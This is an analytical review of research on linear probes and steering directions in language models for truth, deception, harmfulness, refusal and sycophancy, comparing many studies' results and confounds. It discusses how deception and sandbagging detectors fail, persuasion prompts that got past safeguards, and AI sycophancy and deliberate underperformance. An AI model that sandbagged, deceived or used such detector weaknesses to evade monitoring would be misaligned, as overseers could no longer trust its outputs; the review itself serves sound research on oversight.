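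This counts against a direction that tracks truth equally well in any wording. But it doesn't show that the directions respond only to wording, because typos may also make a sentence harder for a model to interpret. Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether each statement was true and measured the probability of its answer. On the simple statements, this method's performance declined faster than that of either kind of probe (a slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe), as one would expect if the statements had become harder for the model to interpret.

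Probes were more robust on marketing and sociology than on history, and the amount of training text on each topic did not explain the difference.

### Deception or text that suggests it

Deception probes face an additional problem because their training data usually contains an instruction to deceive. In a common version of Zou and colleagues' method, the probe uses only the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The text ends before it says anything true or false, so the honest and deceptive examples differ only in their instructions.

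In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes, varying the wording of the instruction, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording explained about 71% of the variation in performance on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained less than 5%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. The result is equally consistent with the probes detecting the content of the instruction, which is the only difference between the two classes in training.

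The standard wording gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. An instruction about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Choosing the best specialised instruction for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues made these choices after seeing the results, so some of the gain comes from selecting the best of many probes. A single instruction that they chose in advance reached 0.721.

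If a probe responds to an instruction or to a model's written admission, it should do worse without that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested this for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing telltale text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 across settings. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes scored 0.51 on the sandbagging models and 0.58 on the bias models, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the original tests with all the text. In these comparisons, the models differed as well as the text, so the missing text may not account for the whole drop.

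Detectors that use only a model's output can make similar mistakes. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested one that classifies text embeddings. It had learned to distinguish which model wrote the text, so it caught 89% of sandbagging when the data mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagged text came from the same model.

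Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes for false alarms, using answers that suggest deception but aren't meant to mislead anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one with honest and dishonest instructions and the other with characters who had a motive to lie. In separate tests, the model was sarcastic about the Mona Lisa, gave wrong answers because a game called for them, and played an actor reciting a student's excuse for late homework.

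Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers in these three tests. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien newly arrived on Earth. The low rates may not mean the probes were more accurate in these cases. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to flag. The paraphrases and translations included comments by the model, which may have lowered the score because the probes averaged over the whole answer.

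The two probes' results differed most for a medieval peasant. The probe trained on characters flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, and the other flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues count all these answers as honest because the peasant doesn't know better. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answers as lies because the assistant has the correct information. So flagging a false answer from such a character would be a mistake in the first study and a success in the second. A truth probe should flag both characters' false claims and the wrong answers in the game. The false alarms are failures only for a probe meant to detect an intention to mislead.

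Gupta and colleagues caution that their results cover two probes on one model and may not apply to other methods.

### Scores that change during a conversation

The context of a statement can also reverse its score. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factual answers to general yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they compared the scores of the correct and wrong answers. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the wrong answers scored higher. Scores along a direction for ethical answers also reversed.

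The direction might have been tracking the answer that the conversation called for, so the researchers fitted a new one on data that included opposite-day examples with the factual answer labelled as correct. They then inserted two longer conversations that the model had not taken part in. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

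After these conversations, the new direction still scored general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The results on consciousness are harder to interpret because people disagree about the subject, and the researchers had to decide which answers to count as factual.

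These reversals are better explained by the model playing a role than by a lasting change in its beliefs. When the researchers gave the model a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the scores, although it contained many false statements. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, perhaps because larger models are better at adapting to a role.

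The study used only a few conversations. It also measured activations after the answer was already in the text, so it doesn't show whether the direction influenced what the model would have said.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then applied the same probe without retraining as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one the user supplied, but it also rose when the user merely asked again and the model repeated its mistake. A measure of truth should have risen only in the first case. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold up in four other models.

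Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to their training data, and von Klinski and colleagues used instructions to answer incorrectly. In both cases, the factual answer differed from the one the prompt asked for. After this training, von Klinski's probe still tracked factual truth when a model played a character in a single exchange, but Lampinen's direction failed in a long conversation about chakras. The two probes read different tokens and learned from different questions, so von Klinski's newer probe might do better in long conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and they leave longer conversations, in which a model drifts into a role without an instruction, for future work.

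## What do directions for harmfulness and sycophancy respond to?

Researchers usually find a direction for harmfulness or refusal by comparing harmful prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 450 from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. As with Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction, a probe could tell the two sources apart by style without detecting harm.

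### Harm, or the way harmful prompts are written?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this with seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probes read the activation at the prompt's last token. They were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets but often failed on other datasets. A probe for Gemma 3 27B, trained on Alpaca and a set of forbidden questions, correctly labelled 89.8% of the harmless prompts in a third dataset, Dolly. But it recognised only 1.2% of the harmful prompts in the AdvBench benchmark and none of those in HarmBench. The probe would have been useless as a filter at this threshold, though the harmful prompts may still have scored somewhat higher than the harmless ones.

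Wang and colleagues then tried a naive Bayes classifier, which doesn't use a language model. It counts how often each word, or each sequence of two or three words, occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new prompt. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and over 95% for most pairs of datasets. Wording alone was therefore enough to predict the labels, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

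A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Gemma 3 4B probe trained on AdvBench and Dolly correctly classified 100% of the original prompts but only 27.5% of the rewritten ones, labelling the rest as harmful. Across three models and eight pairs of datasets, accuracy on the rewritten prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

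Wang and colleagues attribute this to instructional patterns, the format and phrasing typical of prompts in harmful datasets. To check, they had GPT-4o rephrase the rewritten prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The table gives the accuracy of probes that used Alpaca for their harmless examples.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Original | Dangerous words replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
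|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The same harmless content therefore got a different label when its phrasing changed. Some of the errors may occur because the rewritten prompts are odd, since GPT-4o's instructions suggested replacements such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing the harmful originals would be a useful check, because a probe that depends on phrasing should miss many of the paraphrases.

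Alarming words, which Wang and colleagues call trigger words, also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as "How to kill a Python process". Probes on the first layer, where activations contain little information about context, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets. Results were similar for models that had been trained to follow instructions and models that had not.

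When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they asked the models about the original prompts, in which trigger words also indicate the right answer. Asking about "How to make a bread" would have been a fairer comparison.

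### Harmfulness and refusal

A model normally refuses harmful requests, so a direction that separates them from harmless ones might encode the coming refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a direction that makes models refuse harmless instructions when it is added to their activations. To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

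Zhao and colleagues found that activations clustered differently depending on which token they read. In many chat formats, a few formatting tokens follow the user's instruction. At the last token of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one, and the cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

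Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the effects apart, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to make words of refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context. The test works best when the model must choose one of the two answers. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said that a steered model may otherwise ignore the question and decline to answer.

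The harmfulness direction therefore affects how a model judges a request. A direction for alarming words could have the same effect, since adding it might make a cake recipe resemble a dangerous request. The harmless requests that the model refused are better evidence against that explanation. If alarming words caused those refusals and the harmfulness direction tracked such words, it should have grouped these requests with the harmful ones, but it didn't. A detector based on the harmfulness signal also caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safeguards, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%.

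The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because Wang and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, where refusal is prominent in chat models. It can't explain all of the disagreement, since their probes failed just as badly on models without safety training. Testing the harmfulness direction on the rewritten prompts would show whether it also misclassifies harmless prompts, such as one about bread instead of a bomb, as harmful.

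### One name for several behaviours

Researchers use "sycophancy" for flattery, for siding with a user's opinions and for abandoning a correct answer under pressure, among other things. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. One test measures how often a model drops a correct answer after the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% is neutral. The third scores how much the model's advice validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's assumptions.

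| Behaviour | Model | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
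| Sides with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Gives flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Gives flattering advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Gives flattering advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After instruction training, in which a model learns from example prompts and replies, the models were less likely than their base versions to drop correct answers and more likely to show the other two behaviours. If sycophancy were a single trait, we would expect the three measures to rise or fall together.

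The table also suggests that much of the models' sycophancy arose before preference training, which researchers often blame for it. In preference training, a model learns which of two replies people or other models prefer. After instruction training, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It may still have contributed indirectly, because models that had undergone preference training wrote a sizable part of the instruction data.

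### Agreement, praise and truth

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions in models for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. They call agreement sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine when the user's claim is correct. Sycophantic praise is telling the user something like "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. They used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer.

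In Qwen3-30B, the difference-in-means directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), then became somewhat more similar in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with each of them throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction, one layer at a time. The table gives average changes in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if steering there changed the intended behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

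| Model | Direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
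| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

On harder questions about common misconceptions, the effects were still selective but small. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 45.3%.

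These results count against a single sycophancy direction, but they don't require a special representation of sycophantic agreement. By definition, it is agreement with something false, so a model with one direction for agreement and another for truth could produce the same pattern. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and its second is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one:

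| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −1) |
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, 1) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −1) |

Subtracting the average of the other three replies gives (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement and (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement. These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. In an early layer that doesn't yet represent truth, the second number is 0 for every reply, so both directions become (4/3, 0) and their cosine is 1. Both cosines are close to the measured values. This would also explain the selective steering. Adding (1, −1) pushes towards agreement and towards falsehood, and these pushes reinforce each other when the user's claim is false and cancel when it is true.

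A comparison with a truth direction suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In the example, the sycophancy direction has a cosine of −0.71 with the truth direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of −0.22 across attention heads. Steering towards truth made Gemma 3 4B's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct ones. The comparison is indirect because the paper is about models changing their answers after an objection.

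### Features that follow flattery

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite replies in steps, from strong rejection of the user to extreme sycophancy. It then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier based on the features that rose or fell steadily across the steps distinguished sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies with 98.3% accuracy.

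To check whether the features measured politeness or a positive tone instead, they had a judge model score 175 replies on seven attributes. They then correlated each score with the total activity of the selected features, and did the same for random sets of other features.

| Attribute | Correlation, selected features | Average correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.754 | 0.186 |
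| Over-eagerness | 0.712 | 0.176 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.686 | 0.172 |
| Politeness | 0.330 | 0.207 |
| Submissive language | 0.263 | 0.082 |
| Conformity with the user's beliefs | 0.026 | 0.107 |
| Failure to correct the user | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The table suggests that the features mostly track flattery, although Bohacek and colleagues conclude that they track sycophancy and not surface confounders. The researchers count the features' high correlation with positive tone as support, even though positive tone was one of the confounders they set out to rule out. They define sycophancy as favouring a user's preferences at the expense of accuracy, but the two attributes closest to that definition are almost uncorrelated with the features.

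The rewritten replies help explain this. Average flattery rose from 0 to 4 across the steps, on a scale from 0 to 4, while failure to correct the user never exceeded 0.32. One reply at the most sycophantic step addressed the user as "Dearest Supreme Being". Features that respond to such language may not respond to a plain sentence that agrees with a false claim.

### A tendency to say "agree"

Yang and colleagues also extracted a sycophancy direction using Panickssery and colleagues' method, from 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion. The answer that matched the user's opinion was option A in exactly half of the questions, so that the direction wouldn't just encode a preference for one letter.

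Strong steering nevertheless made the models lean towards "Agree", even when the user had rejected the claim. In one question, a user named Mark says that interpretability research is not on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees that most of it is. The sycophantic answer is "Disagree". In 200 of the 300 test questions, A stood for "Agree" and B for "Disagree", so steering could have favoured a letter, a word or the user's opinion. Reversing the order of the options separates these possibilities:

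| What steering favours | User accepts the claim, A is "Agree" | User rejects the claim, A is "Agree" | User accepts the claim, A is "Disagree" | User rejects the claim, A is "Disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A | A | A | A | A |
| The word "Agree" | A | A | B | B |
| The user's opinion | A | B | B | A |

Yang and colleagues also ran the test with the options reversed. In addition, they steered the prompt's tokens and the reply's tokens separately, which helps to show whether steering changes how the model reads the user's message or directly changes its answer. They conclude that, at the layers they had selected, steering's effect on which option letter the model chose dominated the multiple-choice results.

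They also added random directions of the same strength as a control, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. Random directions did reduce sycophancy in Genadi and colleagues' experiments. Without steering, Llama 3.2 3B dropped 51.7% of its correct answers after an objection. Steering its layer activations with a sycophancy probe lowered this to 44.2%, but random directions in its attention heads lowered it to 42.7%. Only the probe directions in selected attention heads did clearly better than random directions, lowering it to 25.0%.

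Yang and colleagues' direction affected free text as well as answer letters. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, adding it raised sycophancy from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. However, all 20 test prompts ended by inviting agreement, as in "I'm winning that bet, aren't I?", so a general tendency to say yes would also raise these scores. A prompt in which the user rejects a claim and then asks whether it is true would distinguish that tendency from sycophancy.

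Yang and colleagues used the same direction to score the models' training data. In each model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction training, which also involved 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But the high-scoring texts contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", and the low-scoring ones were drier and more factual, so these scores may reflect tone. The benchmark scores for each training stage don't depend on the direction.

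### Predicting whether a model will give in

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tried to detect sycophancy before it appears in the text. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions and then faced an objection. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. Qwen gave in most often to simple doubt, and Llama to a user who claimed to be upset.

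The researchers took activations from just before the model's second answer and subtracted those where it kept its first answer from those where it gave in to an objection on the same question. They tested each direction on questions left out of its training, because different objections to one question produce very similar activations. They repeated the procedure 20 times with shuffled labels to see what scores chance would produce. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that showed whether the user had objected at all. Before the analysis, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 that was also two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

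| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the training questions | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On questions left out of training | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither direction passed. In a pilot with 52 cases, Qwen's direction scored 0.81 on its training data but 0.53 on new questions. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, so difference in means could separate so few cases almost however they were labelled.

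The positive control was easy because the objection is visible in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the method would find a subtler signal. Aamir and Bin Adil also caution that larger models, other positions or nonlinear probes might give a different result. Genadi and colleagues' probe reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma 3 4B, but their data included replies that made the task easier. In their example, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the other with "I understand your doubt", so a probe that reads the replies could succeed on wording alone. Their steering seems to affect more than that wording, because in one published case the steered model still apologised but kept its correct answer.

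### Who decides what counts

Labels for harmfulness and sycophancy depend more on human judgment than labels for factual truth do. Anyone can check whether Paris is in France and use the evidence to correct a wrong label, but whether an explanation of how to pick a lock is harmful depends partly on who is asking and how much risk one accepts.

Vennemeyer and colleagues could use arithmetic to check whether the model was right to agree with the user, but they had no such standard for praise. They point out that praising a five-year-old for an easy answer may be sincere. To avoid this ambiguity, they presented the user as a mathematics professor and counted all praise as sycophantic. In the opinion questions, any answer that matches the user's view is labelled sycophantic, even though a model could have good reasons to agree. A probe could reproduce these labels perfectly by detecting only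 whether an answer contains praise or matches the user's view.

As a check, Yang and colleagues extracted a second direction from a different set of questions and found a cosine of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first. But in both sets, users describe themselves and state an opinion, and the answer that agrees with the user is labelled sycophantic. A more informative test would use datasets with different labelling rules and examine the cases where those rules disagree. For simple factual statements, people could check the facts to see which label is right, but for harmfulness and sycophancy they would first have to agree on what they want the direction to detect.

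## Does the model use the direction when it answers?

A score along a direction can track a concept perfectly even if nothing later in the network depends on it, so Harding's use criterion requires more than an accurate probe. Researchers look for evidence of use by adding the direction to the model's activations or removing it. The direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour.

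Neither test alone settles whether the model uses the direction when it answers. Adding a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, and removing one it does normally use may change nothing if the model has a backup.

The best-known evidence about truth directions concerns whether they are sufficient to change a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along a truth direction instead of removing it, as did Ravfogel and colleagues when they steered Llama 3 8B.

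### What a successful push leaves open

A direction that makes a model tell users that their false claims are right might encode agreement, but it might also encode a cheerful tone, a flattering persona or the word "yes".

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered Gemma 2 2B using only the output vectors of two tokens. The model normally puts a row of backticks before JSON, a data format that here begins with a curly bracket. They subtracted the backticks' vector from the bracket's and added the result to the activations in layers 20 to 25. The backticks disappeared from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had this effect. Adding the bracket's vector raises the bracket's score, so we don't need a concept of formatting to explain the result.

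A push can also move an activation further than ordinary text would, and later layers may then respond in unusual ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths, including writing with a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but adding them together produced an unrelated third. Hewitt optimized the vectors to have these effects, so they don't show that difference-in-means directions behave the same way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and asks anyone who considers them more natural to define "natural".

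Adding random directions of the same size at least shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a learned direction for correct answers had a statistically significant effect on 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA. A random direction changed accuracy by −0.8 percentage points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, neither significantly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports positive results from adding and removing directions for moral foundations (broad types of moral concern) in OLMo 2 7B. But it describes these checks as preliminary because they lack a comparison with random directions.

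### Good detectors can be poor levers

Galeone and colleagues found a direction that separated two kinds of question perfectly but wasn't a good way to control the model's answers. One might expect it to do both if the model relied on it to decide what to say. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and used the difference in means between the two kinds of question as the direction. When they added this direction, the model declined to answer less often and made up more answers. They suggest that the direction captured differences in the structure of the prompts.

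Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar mismatch in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time, such a probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.006). A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

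The better probe's direction was less effective for steering. It made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in that model, even when the push was larger than a typical activation. Jayabahu also steered a model that lied on instruction. On trials where the secret bit was 1, the better probe's direction gave between 37% and 52% truthful answers, depending on the strength of the push, while the ally-only direction gave between 16% and 93%. The ally-only direction may have worked better because it was closer to the answer the model was about to give. Jayabahu cautions that each push had the same sign on every trial, so it could have favoured one answer regardless of the truth.

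*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared detection and control across two kinds of deception by Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive (instructed), while others gave it only an incentive to deceive (spontaneous). Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception (AUROC 0.999), but probes trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception (0.918).

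Steering was usually more effective with the directions from instructed deception. The table shows a judge model's deception scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
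| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Detection and steering also worked best at different tokens. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604), but directions computed there steered better than directions from the reply. At that token, the model has processed any instruction to deceive but hasn't started its reply, so adding the instructed direction may work much like adding the instruction. If so, the high scores in the table show that the model can follow such an instruction, but they don't show that it uses the same direction when it deceives on its own.

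Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did the same for 86%. Random directions did the same for 35%, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. Only a small number of scenarios had produced fabrications. Luikham added and subtracted directions but never removed one, so the study doesn't test whether the directions are necessary.

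There may be no general rule about which method finds the best direction for detecting a behaviour and which finds the best one for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with difference in means on Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and difference in means was better at steering it, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data.

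### Adding and removing sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested whether directions are both sufficient and necessary for sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager seeking approval for misleading results. In each, the model played a neutral character and three sycophantic ones: one who wants harmony, one who flatters to win approval and one who fears conflict. They subtracted the neutral character's activation from each sycophantic character's and kept the strongest patterns in these differences.

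To test sufficiency, they ran the model as the neutral character, added a sycophantic character's average difference along eight of these directions, and measured how much of that character's full shift in behaviour this recovered. To test necessity, they ran the model as a sycophantic character, removed 32 directions, and measured how much its next-token prediction changed. They subtracted the effect of removing random directions from both this change and the change caused by erasing the whole layer, then divided the first result by the second.

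| Character | Shift recovered by adding (layer 18), with standard deviation | Relative effect of removing (layer 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Wants harmony | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 6.3% |
| Fears conflict | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 1.2% |

Another method of choosing the directions raised the flatterer's figure for removal to only 6.8%. The recovery of 0.98 is the most reliable of the three figures, since the other two varied enormously between situations. But reaching 0.98 took several directions, and with only one, as in most steering, the flatterer's recovery was 0.36.

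The figures of 0.98 and 7% measure different things. Erasing a whole layer also removes information about grammar and topic, so directions that completely controlled sycophancy, and nothing else, could still get a low percentage. There may also have been little effect to undo at the token the researchers measured. In layer 40, near the end of the network, the predictions for the sycophantic characters were already close to those for the neutral one, with a KL divergence (0 for identical predictions) between 0.05 and 0.11.

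The removal also affected only the last token of the prompt, in one layer, so later layers could still use the description of the character in the prompt. A fairer comparison would remove the directions throughout the reply and measure the change in behaviour on the same scale used for adding them.

### A scholar from the year 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether truth directions are necessary for a persona to change a model's answers. With the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) labelled 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3% to 6% at baseline. The truth probes' scores for these beliefs also shifted towards "true".

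Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised a model's acceptance of these falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in the effect would leave acceptance at about 57%. If the persona had changed the answers through the truth directions, removing them should have undone most of the effect.

Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. This probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh infers that the persona acts through some other feature there. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a light form of finetuning.

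Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in these model families but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes.

When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted a model to play historical characters, its answers changed with little movement along the truth direction, and in Ghosh's study they changed even without it. Both results suggest that a persona can affect what a model says mostly without using the directions these probes find.

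The model's ordinary answers could still depend on its truth directions, even if the scholar's answers don't. One could test this by removing the directions when the model has no persona and checking whether it accepts more than the usual 3% to 6% of the falsehoods.

### Spare copies

The main objection to removal tests is that a model may store the same information in several places, so removing one copy could have little effect even if the model normally uses all of them. Jain and colleagues explain their own results this way.

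An invented example shows why the usual tests can't rule this out. Suppose two numbers, a and b, are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so a probe could read the truth from either. In one model, the answer depends on a + b. In another, it depends on b alone, unless a push takes a above 2, in which case a is added to b. Both models answer "true" if the total is positive and "false" if it is negative. For a false statement, the totals are:

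| Change | Model that uses both copies | Model that normally ignores a |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 |
| Add 4 to a | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a | −1 | −1 |
| Remove b | −1 | 0 |
| Remove a and b | 0 | 0 |

Adding to *a* changes the answer to "true" in both models, and removing *a* leaves it at "false" in both. These tests therefore can't distinguish a direction that the model uses from one that matters only when a large amount is added. The models differ when *b* is missing, because *a* can still produce the right answer in the first model but not in the second.

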